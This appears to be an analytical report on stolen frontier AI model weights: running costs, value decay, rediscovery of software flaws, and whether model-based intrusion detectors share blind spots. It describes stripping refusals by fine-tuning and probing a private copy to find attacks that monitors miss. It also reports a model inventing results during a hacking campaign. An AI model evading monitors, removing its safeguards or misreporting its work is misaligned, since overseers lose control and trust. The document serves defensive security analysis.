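Some security professionals think hostile states already have access to restricted models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner of the firm Contrast Security, who said that if a random online forum could get in, the model had "already been breached by China". He reasoned that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. His worry about passwords and keys is fair, but he offered no evidence of a Chinese breach. A state that got in through a partner's account would lose the model when Anthropic closed the account, unless it had also stolen the weights.

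### What the developer can no longer see

The hacking cases in Anthropic's September report show how much a developer can learn when attackers use its service. In one case, a group that Anthropic believes to be Russian spies targeted more than twenty organisations, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group used AI for almost every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also watched for signs that security products had recognised the group's malware, then rewrote the malware.

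Because the hackers were using Claude through Anthropic's service, Anthropic could see their targets, their tools and one operator's nickname. It disrupted the operation, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with authorities and other companies. If the same hackers had run a stolen copy on their own machines, Anthropic would have had no such record and might not have known that AI was involved.

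Other defenders would still have had evidence to work with, because attacks leave traces on victims' networks whoever runs the model. The same hackers took over the guest wifi systems of hotels to deliver malicious software, and in July 2026 Microsoft published its own report on that method. Intelligence from Anthropic may have helped Microsoft, so the case doesn't prove that outsiders would have found everything on their own.

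Monitoring by the developer is also far from a complete defence. Anthropic's report describes several criminal groups that the company suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. They used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In another attack, they used a single stolen developer credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A warning the next day would have been too late to prevent that, though it could have stopped them from attacking someone else.

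The report describes only operations that Anthropic found, so it cannot show how often monitoring works. When its weights are stolen, a developer loses a way to cut attacks short and warn victims, but it never had a reliable way to prevent every attack.

For a spy agency, privacy may matter as much as the model's extra capability. An agency that uses the service reveals its targets, methods and stolen material to a foreign company that may pass them on. With the weights, it can practise for months without revealing any of this, and can test attacks on its own copy of the model that the defender uses to detect them.

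### What the thief needs to run the copy

Sella Nevo, whose team wrote RAND's study of weight security, told Luisa Rodriguez in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that there is "almost nothing to stop an actor" who has the weights from abusing the model. The developer can no longer monitor how the thief uses the model, and the thief can remove its learned refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples.

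Running a large model costs far less than training one, but it is still too expensive for many attackers. Closed developers seldom publish the size of their models, so Kimi K3 can stand in for a stolen one. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, or learned numbers, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. If each takes up 4 bits, and a byte is 8 bits, the weights need

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

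The thief needs at least ten accelerators, the chips that run AI models, to hold the 1,400 gigabytes of weights if each chip has 141 gigabytes of memory. Ten would leave only 10 gigabytes for working memory, which holds the text and tool results the model is using. That is very little for a model that can take in a million tokens at once. Sixteen accelerators, in two servers of eight, would leave about 850 gigabytes. If the thief instead stored each parameter in 8 bits, which usually keeps the model closer to its original quality, the weights alone would fill twenty accelerators.

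At an assumed rent of $4 an hour per accelerator, sixteen would cost about $46,000 a month. An intelligence service or a successful criminal gang could easily pay that, but a lone hacker probably could not for long. Retraining the model takes more memory than running it, though removing refusals is a tiny job compared with the original training. A thief who rents the machines also depends on a cloud company that could cut off access.

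A bigger difficulty for the thief is getting enough computing power to run the model at scale. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. A thief elsewhere could run a few long tasks at a time while the developer runs thousands. But an attack may need only a few. The same paper cites Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that a full attempt at a simulated company break-in cost about £65 with the best public model of early 2026. Limited hardware would hinder a thief with a single target much less than one who wanted to search huge amounts of code.

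It would also be hard to make money by selling access to a stolen copy. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price. A public service would also expose the theft. Banerjee suggests that developers could train a model to react to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any service they suspected of running a stolen copy. He says he wrote the post hastily, but his reasoning on this point is sound. A thief who would be harmed by exposure would probably use the copy in private or sell it quietly.

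Building a scaffold is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Anthropic notes that anyone can download frameworks such as PentAGI, which reproduce much of the software that the Chinese hackers built around Claude in 2025. Thieves would still have to make a framework work well with the stolen model.

State-linked hackers already seem to use such tools. On 4 December 2026, the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to break into several US government agencies, including networks used by the CIA and FBI. The extent of the breaches is unclear. The Chinese embassy said that China opposes hacking and accused others of spreading disinformation, according to the Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*.

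Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* reports that a Chinese engineer released Artex in summer 2026 to help organisations defend themselves, and that attackers then turned it to their own use. The tool floods targets with attempts to exploit known flaws they have not patched. Neither outlet mentions stolen weights, and nobody has publicly confirmed a theft. If the reporting is right, attackers can get into sensitive networks by using AI to exploit old flaws quickly. A stolen frontier model would help them most against targets that have fixed those flaws, because they would need to find new ones.

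Stealing the weights does not give a thief the skilled people needed to supervise the model. In the 2025 campaign, Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or made up results, so the hackers had to check its work. The National Cyber Security Centre also found that current models tend to generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, which makes them fairly easy to detect. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore needs someone who can recognise a bad plan.

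Anthropic, by contrast, argues that attackers no longer need much skill to carry out sophisticated attacks, and it cites individuals who ran campaigns that would have needed teams a year earlier. But those individuals were using a service that Anthropic's engineers kept running. A thief has to keep the model running as well as do the hacking. This favours states and well-organised gangs, which also have the best chance of stealing the weights.

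### How quickly the copy loses value

When Rodriguez asked whether stolen weights lose their value once the developer has a newer model, Nevo said it depends on the thief's purpose. If a country wants the best models for its economy, its stolen copy will fall behind, although Nevo thought the theft could still put the country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Someone who wants to do "something terrible" needs only a model that is good enough, so a newer model from the developer does not make the stolen one less dangerous.

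Banerjee doubts that stolen weights are worth much if open-weight models are close behind. He makes an exception for unreleased models, especially any that speed up AI research, because a lagging country could use them to catch up.

Nevo and Banerjee disagree less than they seem to, because Nevo is describing what the thief can do with the weights and Banerjee how much of that the thief could have done without them. Events since Nevo's interview favour Banerjee on the second question. Open-weight models catch up so quickly that an advantage of years now looks too high an estimate, at least for hacking. A state far from the frontier might still gain years over what it could build alone, but it can now start from open-weight models instead.

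On harm, Nevo has the better argument. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. A model well behind the frontier could therefore still get through occasionally. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time:

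1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

Ten attempts with one success are too few for a reliable estimate. Real attempts are also not independent, because a failed attack may alert the victim, who can then block the next one. But against a company that neither watches its network nor installs patches, an old copy of the model would work about as well in a year as it does today. It might work better, because the thief could improve the scaffold or train the model further on new attack methods.

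The stolen copy should become less useful sooner against the lab that lost the weights than against other targets. The lab can use its successor model to check code that the stolen model has already searched, and fix any flaws it finds. The thief would then depend on flaws that the stronger model missed or that the lab has not yet fixed.

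## Would the thief's copy find software flaws that the lab's copy missed?

A thief who turns a stolen model on the lab's software repeats a search that the lab has already made. The lab has probably found and fixed whatever the model finds easily. Whatever the model reliably misses is still in the code, but the thief's copy will seldom find it either. A blind spot in the model therefore partly protects the lab against its own stolen weights, though not against human experts or other models. (With detectors, an overlap of this kind may help the intruder instead.)

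The protection is only partial because a language model's output is partly random. Two runs of the same model on the same code produce different lists of flaws, so the thief may find a flaw that the lab missed by chance. How often that happens depends on how many times the lab has run the model on the code and how much the results differ between runs.

### What repeated audits leave behind

Suppose that a single audit finds flaw *i* with probability pᵢ, and that the lab fixes everything it finds. The thief's first audit turns up this flaw only if all *k* of the lab's audits missed it, which has probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, and his own audit then finds it. Adding up over all the flaws gives the number he should expect to find:

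Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

In an invented example, a program has 1,000 flaws. In any one audit, the model has a 50% chance of finding each of 400 flaws, a 10% chance of finding each of another 300, and a 0.1% chance of finding each of the last 300, which are its blind spot. If the lab has never audited the code, the thief's first audit should find 200 + 30 + 0.3, or about 230 flaws. If the lab has done five audits, the thief's first audit should find about 24 flaws that the lab missed.

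The table also shows what an attacker with a different model would find. That model is equally good on the first 700 flaws but has a 10% chance of finding each of the last 300.

| Audits by the lab | Thief's first audit, same model | Attacker's first audit, different model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230 | 260 |
| 1 | 127 | 157 |
| 5 | 24 | 54 |
| 20 | 4 | 33 |

Five audits cut the number of flaws the thief finds by nearly 90%, to 24, even though 488 of the 1,000 flaws are still in the code. Most of the 24 come from the middle group. For a given *k*, the term pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᵏ is largest when pᵢ is 1/(k + 1), so after five audits the flaws that help a thief most are those the model finds about one time in six. The lab has already fixed nearly all the easier ones, and the thief is unlikely to find the harder ones.

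A thief who runs twenty audits after the lab's five does much better. He should find about 174 flaws, because each audit gives him another chance at the middle group. The lab can run as many audits beforehand. If it had also run twenty, he would find only about 38 flaws in his twenty.

An intruder may need only one good flaw, so even a large reduction in flaws can leave him enough. Suppose one flaw in fifty (another invented figure) would let him into something valuable. His first audit would then have about a 99% chance of finding at least one such flaw if the lab had never audited the code, 38% if it had run five audits and 8% if it had run twenty. But if he ran twenty audits after the lab's five, his chance would rise to about 97%, so the lab's audits protect it much better against a short search than a long one.

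### Rediscovery before and after AI

Before AI could do this work, researchers studied how often two people found the same flaw, mainly to judge whether governments could safely keep flaws secret for their own use. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits. After a year, outsiders had found and published only about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical stockpile. On average, an exploit and its flaw lasted almost seven years.

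In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) estimated a higher rate. Using public records of more than 4,300 flaws in software such as Chrome and Android, they estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws had at least two independent discoverers within a year. RAND's researchers could count only rediscoveries that became public, and the flaws they studied came from people who had chosen them for secret use, so the two results conflict less than they appear to. Both suggest that a second human searcher usually found different flaws from the first.

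AI tools seem to have changed this. In March 2026 the Linux kernel maintainer Willy Tarreau wrote in *Significant raise of reports* (wtarreau, 2026) that the kernel's security list now received duplicate reports every day, which had "never happened before". Two people would report the same flaw after using the same or slightly different tools. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) reports that in May Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator, told people who had found a bug with AI that "the chances are somebody else found it too".

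Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* describes new Linux kernel project rules that require people to report AI-found bugs publicly instead of on the private security list. The rules reflect the belief that there is little point in keeping a flaw secret if anyone with the same tool can find it.

We can't tell from these complaints how much two searches overlap, because far more people are now searching. Reports to Tarreau's list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of reports, so duplicates would have become much more common even if any two reports were no more likely to match. Repeated runs on the same code measure overlap better.

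### How much two runs overlap

*The History Is the Detector* (2026) contains the closest real test of the formula. It describes a system that turns past security fixes into rules, uses ordinary software to find places in a program where a rule might apply, and has a language model assess each place. Its developers ran it ten times on an old version of Pillow, a Python image library. OpenAI's small model gpt-5-mini assessed the same 8,115 places in each run.

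Single runs reported between 125 and 147 flaws. Together, the ten runs reported 243 different flaws, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. On average, any five runs found about 208 of these (85.7%), and the other five added about 35. If a lab had fixed everything from five runs, a thief's first run would have found roughly ten new flaws, compared with about 134 in untouched code. That is a drop of more than 90%, slightly larger than in the invented example.

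The 243 items were the model's own judgments, though, and nobody confirmed them by running the code. Nearly all the disagreement came from the model judging the same place in the code flawed in one run and harmless in another. These changes were clustered, since the model judged several places together and tended to change its judgment of all of them at once. Clustering makes the thief's results more variable, so he might find nothing new in one run and a dozen flaws in the next. The number of flaws he should expect to find stays the same, because the formula adds up each flaw separately.

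*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) provides the best evidence on confirmed flaws. It tested 24 combinations of model and supporting software, running each twice on a product that passes requests to language models. The product's flaws were not public at the time, so the models could not have remembered published reports of them. The most productive model, GLM-5.3, found an average of 121 confirmed security flaws per run and 160 different ones across both runs. If a lab had run GLM-5.3 once and fixed every flaw it found, a thief running the same model once would still have found about 39 others, a third of what he would otherwise have found.

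In the invented example, one earlier audit leaves the thief more than half of the flaws he would have had without it. Real runs of GLM-5.3 overlapped more than the runs in that example. Across all the models, an average run found between 68% and 91% of the flaws that two runs found together, so a second run increased the total by about 10% to 50%.

Other studies find that some flaws turn up almost every time and others almost never:

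- Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, had Claude models check ten small JavaScript programs five times each. When a model found a flaw that Snyk's own scanner had also found, it did so in all five runs 85% of the time. Half of its other reports appeared only once, and some of those were false alarms. Snyk sells the scanner that set the standard, so the study is better evidence about consistency than about accuracy.
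- In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), an AI system tried to reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. It succeeded with 56 in one round and 52 in another, and with 63 in at least one of them. A third attempt at the failures added one more, and later attempts added none.
- *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found much less stability. No model gave consistent results over three identical searches, and several did about as well as a coin flip, although Google's Gemini came close to repeating itself.

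*Patch-to-PoC* measured an easier task than discovery, since the system was told in advance that each flaw existed. But its result is the most reassuring for a lab, because a thief who inherited the system after three rounds could have run it many more times and found nothing new. The web study is the least reassuring, because flaws that an audit is about as likely to miss as to find still turn up after two or three audits. In both cases, the lab can learn how much a thief might still find by repeating its own audits until they produce nothing new.

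### Same weights, different tools

All these measurements keep the scaffold fixed, but a thief may have to build his own. Doing so can let him find flaws that the model misses in the lab's scaffold, though it may also be a handicap.

People later disclosed 21 flaws in the version of Pillow used in the experiment, and the ten runs together reported only four of them. The model never received the code for 16 of the other 17, because the surrounding software either failed to select it or filtered it out. Neither rerunning the model nor using a stronger one with the same software could help with those. A lab that saw only the results might wrongly conclude that its model could not detect these flaws.

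The same developers tested several systems on an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library. They counted how many of 64 flaws disclosed afterwards each system found. With the same weights, Claude Opus 4.8 found 15 when run in a scaffold that Anthropic publishes and 3 when run in one from Visa. The developers' own system found 33 with gpt-5-mini, while OpenAI's scanner found 22 with the much stronger GPT-5.5. The developers chose the test and ran the other systems with default settings, so the ranking deserves some suspicion. Those choices less easily explain the fivefold gap between the Anthropic and Visa scaffolds, because the developers did not build either scaffold and neither was designed for this test.

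Every system missed the same 21 of the 64 flaws. One was the reuse of a number that an encryption method should use only once. Spotting this error requires following a series of messages, but the developers' rules check for danger at a single place in the code. Four more were in hand-written assembly code and a header file that none of the systems could parse. Both look like shared blind spots, but a thief could remove the second one by writing some ordinary software.

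Stronger models may depend less on their scaffolds. Galea Curmi and Wilde compared a bare prompt with detailed instructions and a map of how the parts of the program connect. The small model Gemma went from 13 confirmed flaws to 25.5 on average, while GPT-5.5 found 80 either way. They ran each set-up only twice, and the figures varied a lot between runs. The extra context also changed which flaws the models found, even where it didn't change the total. Models with the map reported fewer passwords written to log files and more ways for an outsider to make the server send requests on their behalf. So a thief whose scaffold is no better than the lab's may still find different flaws.

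The formula can account for this by using separate probabilities, qᵢ, for the thief, who then expects to find Σ qᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᵏ flaws that the lab missed. The right-hand column of the earlier table shows the result for a different model. The same calculation applies if the thief runs the same model in a scaffold that shows it code the lab's scaffold left out.

He could also retrain the model, perhaps on published flaws and their fixes. If that gave it a 10% chance of finding each flaw in the old blind spot, he would find 54 flaws after the lab's five audits instead of 24. Giving the model written rules might be easier than retraining it. The Pillow and wolfSSL system gets much of its ability from 1,033 such rules, based on past fixes, and needs no retraining. But the lab can add the same rules to its own scaffold, even before the theft.

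Another developer's model seems to add more when the models can search more freely. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's test, two runs of GLM-5.3 found 60% of the 265 flaws that all the models found together, and 38 flaws were each found by only one model. The other models had 46 runs between them, so some of their extra findings came from running more times. On Pillow, ten runs of gpt-5-mini covered at least 97% of what three stronger OpenAI models reported. The scaffold had already determined where the models looked, which left little room for their findings to differ.

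Even closely related models can miss different flaws. In Snyk's test, Claude Opus 4.6 never found cross-site request forgery, a flaw that lets a malicious website act in the name of a logged-in user, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found it every time. The test contained few flaws of each type, so this example doesn't establish a general rate.

A lab preparing for the theft of its own model should audit its software with that model again, using several scaffolds. In the invented example, a sixth audit with the lab's own model reduces the number of flaws the thief's first audit will find from 24 to 19, and an audit with a different model does no better. The different model mainly finds flaws that the stolen one could hardly find, so repairing them protects the lab against other attackers.

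Repeated runs are cheap for both sides. A run of GPT-5.5 on Pillow cost about $900, so twenty would cost around $18,000. A lab runs far more code than one image library, but a thief can concentrate on the few programs he has to get through to reach what he wants. Anyone can download the code for Pillow or wolfSSL, but the thief can apply the formula to the lab's private software only if he stole that code too. Otherwise his copy has to probe the software from outside, where many flaws are harder to find.

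### Flaws that the lab has found but not fixed

So far the lab has fixed everything it found. Suppose instead that a random fifth of its findings are still open when the thief arrives. He can find these as well as the flaws that the lab missed, so if *u* is the unfixed share, his first audit should find

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᵏ + *u* Σ pᵢ[1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

After five audits, this comes to about 65 flaws instead of 24. Most of the extra 41 are easy flaws that any decent model would find.

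The lab's five audits found about 512 flaws in total, so a list of a fifth of them has about 102. An intruder who copies that list gets more flaws than he would find in his first audit with the stolen model. He doesn't need expensive chips, and he doesn't have to sort real flaws from false alarms because the lab's engineers have already done it. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's test, between 5.5% and 34.5% of the security reports that survived the models' own checks were rejected or remained unproven. The engineers' reports may also explain how to trigger each flaw.

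The actual backlog of unpatched flaws is large. By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Security firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 of these, and about nine in ten were real. Of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, 455 were still unpatched. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed ones, so maintainers didn't know about them and could not start fixing them. A copy of Anthropic's list would therefore have contained up to about 1,280 serious flaws without a known fix on that day.

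Anthropic said the number of patches was low partly because many reports were recent, and that it may have missed fixes maintainers made without announcing them. But some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and many open-source projects rely on volunteers.

The Zero Day Initiative buys software flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. According to Mosk, before Glasswing launched, the commercial vendors in the programme fixed only 28% of the flaws reported to them this way within 90 days, and a fix typically took about 110 days. They did not become slower after the launch. Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu usually shipped a fix within about a day of a flaw in their software becoming public. Mosk also cites a study of zero-day attacks in which flaws stayed unpatched for a median of 9 days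 and a mean of 34 days after someone detected the attack.

Most of the delay therefore comes before publication, while only the finder and the vendor know about the flaw. This is normally the safer part of the wait, because few attackers are likely to find the same flaw in those months. But an attacker who steals the list of flaws doesn't need to find them, and may have the whole 110 days to exploit them unless the vendor learns of the theft.

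A lab should be able to fix its own code faster than open-source volunteers. Anthropic reported that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own software. The scanning service those customers used has been using Mythos 5 since August to find flaws and suggest fixes, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), but a human still has to approve every patch. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, which publishes Ubuntu, has also sped up, moving to a two-week update cycle because AI finds so many bugs.

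Finding flaws faster than engineers can fix them may do more harm than good. Suppose the lab in the example can fix only 410 flaws. Running twenty audits instead of five would raise the number it finds from 512 to about 669, and the number left unfixed from 102 to about 260. The lab could choose better which flaws to fix first, but it would not fix any more of them, and anyone who stole its list of unfixed flaws would get two and a half times as many.

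The list does not include every open flaw. Labs can reduce the number of reports that engineers have to read by asking the model to check its own findings, but the model sometimes rejects reports of real flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde examined 1,232 reports that models had rejected in this second check, and 680 described real flaws. Many of these duplicated reports that the models had kept, but the models still lost about one in ten of the real flaws they had found. A thief who skips the second check, or runs it differently, could recover the lost flaws, and so could anyone who copied the lab's file of rejected reports.

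The list goes out of date faster than the model, though. Once the lab has fixed all 102 flaws, the list is useless against it, but the thief can still run the model on new code or other companies' software. The list is therefore worth more to an intruder who wants to get into the lab soon, and the weights to one who has many targets or expects the lab to notice the theft and fix every flaw it knew about.

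### Code that the model wrote

The formula also assumes that the code stays the same, which is false at an AI lab. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic measured this itself, and the figure covers all merged code, so it does not show how much of the software guarding the weights came from Claude.

New code gives the thief flaws that the lab has had less time to look for. Suppose that the lab adds code with fifty flaws, in the same proportions as before, and audits it once. The thief's first audit would find about six of them. It would also find 24 of the thousand older flaws, which the lab has audited for five times. The new code would have a twentieth as many flaws as the old code, but the thief would find a quarter as many in it. If AI lets a lab write code faster, the lab also has to audit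 faster to keep the same lead over a thief.

The same model may write the code, review it and later attack it. A flaw then gets into the finished program only if the model introduced it and missed it in review. The remaining flaws are therefore disproportionately ones the model is bad at finding, and a stolen copy should be bad at finding them too. This makes the code safer against the thief than against an attacker using a different model, which would not have the same blind spots.

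If the lab's copy misses a flaw in a routine review, that is only weak evidence that the thief's copy would miss it too. In a routine review, the model examines one change for a short time, while a thief can give the same model the whole program, many hours and the instruction to break in. A flaw that arises from the combination of two harmless-looking changes might escape every review and still be easy to find in an audit of the whole program.

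Models can also repeat the same mistake. One of the programs in Snyk's test contained a function that looked like a database query but only printed some text. All 25 Claude runs, across three models, reported that an attacker could use it to tamper with the database, but there was no database. This false alarm would waste a thief's time as well as the lab's. If models can share a false alarm this consistently, they may also all miss the same real flaw, and a second opinion from a sibling model may not help.

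One remedy is to test fixes by running them. The Pillow and wolfSSL system does this because its developers argue that a model cannot certify its own patch. They run the attack against the program, apply the patch and run the attack again. Then they remove the patch and check that the attack still works without it, which catches patches that stopped the attack only by breaking the program. All 23 patches in a small trial passed, though 12 were for practice programs and the developers did not rerun the tests independently. Passing shows only that the patch blocks that particular attack. A thief's copy could look for another way to reach the same flaw, so the lab has to audit the repaired code again to rule that out.

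## Do detectors built on the stolen model share its blind spots?

A model's blind spots partly protect the lab when a thief uses his copy to search the lab's code, but they hurt the lab when it uses the model to check its logs and flag intruders. An attack the model doesn't recognise gets through, and an intruder with a copy of the model can look for such attacks by testing them on it.

Copies of a model tend to err on the same cases, so three copies monitoring for intruders give the lab fewer than three independent chances to detect one. This was already true before the theft, but it may matter more afterwards if the intruder uses the stolen copy to plan the break-in, since a plan that looks ordinary to one copy may look ordinary to another. The intruder can benefit from this without knowing anything about the detector.

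A more ambitious thief can study his private copy to learn where it errs, without the monitoring a customer would face. Researchers have measured how often models happen to make the same errors, but how much a thief can learn from deliberate study depends on his skill and patience, which no benchmark measures.

### How often two detectors miss the same attack

Error correlation, written *r*, measures how much more often two systems fail on the same case than independent systems would. Suppose that one detector misses a share m₁ of all attacks and another misses m₂. The share that both miss is

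m₁m₂ + r√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

The product m₁m₂ is the share of attacks both detectors would miss if their misses were independent, and the rest of the joint miss rate comes from their shared blind spots. If each detector misses 10% of attacks, both miss 1% when *r* is 0 and 6.4% when *r* is 0.6. When *r* is 1, they miss the same 10%, so the second detector catches nothing the first one misses.

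For three or more detectors, one has to assume something about how they share their errors. A simple assumption is that a fraction *r* of attacks are all-or-nothing, so that either every detector catches them or none does, and that the detectors err independently on the rest. If each misses a share *m*, then all *N* detectors miss

rm + (1 − r)mᴺ

For two detectors, this gives the same answer as the general formula. With a miss rate of 10% each, the share of attacks that every detector misses is:

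| Error correlation | Two detectors | Three detectors | Ten detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | Practically none |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Extra detectors shrink only the mᴺ term, which is already small with two detectors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studies AI models that grade other models' work, makes the same point with an "effective" number of judges. A standard formula for this number is N/(1 + (N − 1)r), which never exceeds 1/r. Ten detectors with an *r* of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and a thousand would be equivalent to less than 1.7.

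*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves a related result about AI monitors that share an underlying model. Adding more of these monitors does not reduce their common blind spot. But the proof assumes that the blind spot exists and cannot show how large it is.

Two copies of one model do not have an *r* of exactly 1, because a second run catches some of what the first missed by chance, as with code audits.

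### Where the argument comes from

Engineers argued about shared errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method delivers its promised reliability only if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

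Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified missile-defence problem, working from the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. In fact, this happened on 1,255 cases, and on two of them eight programs failed at once.

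Sharing a university did not explain the common faults, because they appeared at both universities. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer works to limited precision. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They had tested only one small problem, with student programmers. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it.

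If difficulty alone can make errors coincide, even detectors with nothing in common will miss some of the same intrusions, because a quiet intrusion is hard for any detector to catch. A lab can realistically aim for a low *r*, but it should not expect zero.

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied a similar argument to attacks. They argued that spare machines protect against random faults but not against an attack on a flaw that all the machines share, and that only using different kinds of machine can help with such an attack. Windows then made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States. They called this a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. Geer later wrote, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, that Stephanie Forrest had probably used the word first, in 1997. The report came from a trade association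 that had opposed Microsoft in antitrust proceedings, but the distinction between faults and attacks doesn't depend on who published it.

The farming comparison can mislead. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical paper about automated hiring and lending, warns against condemning monoculture based on "a quick analogy with agriculture". Using one system everywhere can make sense if it is much better than the alternatives. Whether it makes sense for detectors depends on how similar different models' errors are.

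### How alike language models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. It used two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. On the smaller one, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. On the larger one, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing.

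Whether two models came from the same company made surprisingly little difference to how often they agreed on their mistakes, raising agreement by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger. Sharing an architecture added another 8 points on the larger leaderboard. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

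Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so raw agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. An older measure, error consistency, removes that effect:

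(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The measure is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always succeed and fail together. Goel and colleagues refined it by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability that a model gives to each answer. They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained only a little of this trend.

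Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. This is about the closest the research comes to testing a detector that evaluates the output of its own stolen copy. The evidence is suggestive at best, because grading exam answers is very different from judging whether a series of logins is suspicious.

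Combining programs written by AI models can reduce failures even when the programs share some faults. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the missile-defence experiment with 23 AI models instead of students and kept 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Yet majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of all possible trios never failed.

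*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among different models achieved about 43% of the gain in reliability that independent errors would have allowed, compared with less than 30% for voting among programs from a single model.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among fifteen models was right on 84% of questions and the best single model on 90%. For 98% of the questions, at least one of the fifteen was right, but a wrong answer sometimes won the vote. A security team can instead investigate whenever any detector raises an alarm, as the formulas for joint misses assume, but it then also has to investigate every detector's false alarms.

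False alarms can be a heavy burden. In one test in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 72 of 78 flawed code samples but also flagged 31 of 72 sound ones. OpenAI's Codex 5.3 flagged 11 of the sound ones. A team that investigated every report from both models would face between 31 and 42 false alarms, depending on how many the models shared. The study seems to promote its own security model, so its rankings deserve caution, but it also reports some samples that every model got wrong, including its own.

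### Why these numbers may not carry over to intrusion detection

The 60% figure from Kim and colleagues measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. A detector can miss an attack in only one way, by not flagging it, so the figure is not a value of *r* and does not belong in the formula for joint misses. Error consistency is much closer to what a lab needs. For two detectors with the same miss rate, error consistency calculated on attacks equals *r* exactly, but Goel and colleagues calculated their version on exam questions.

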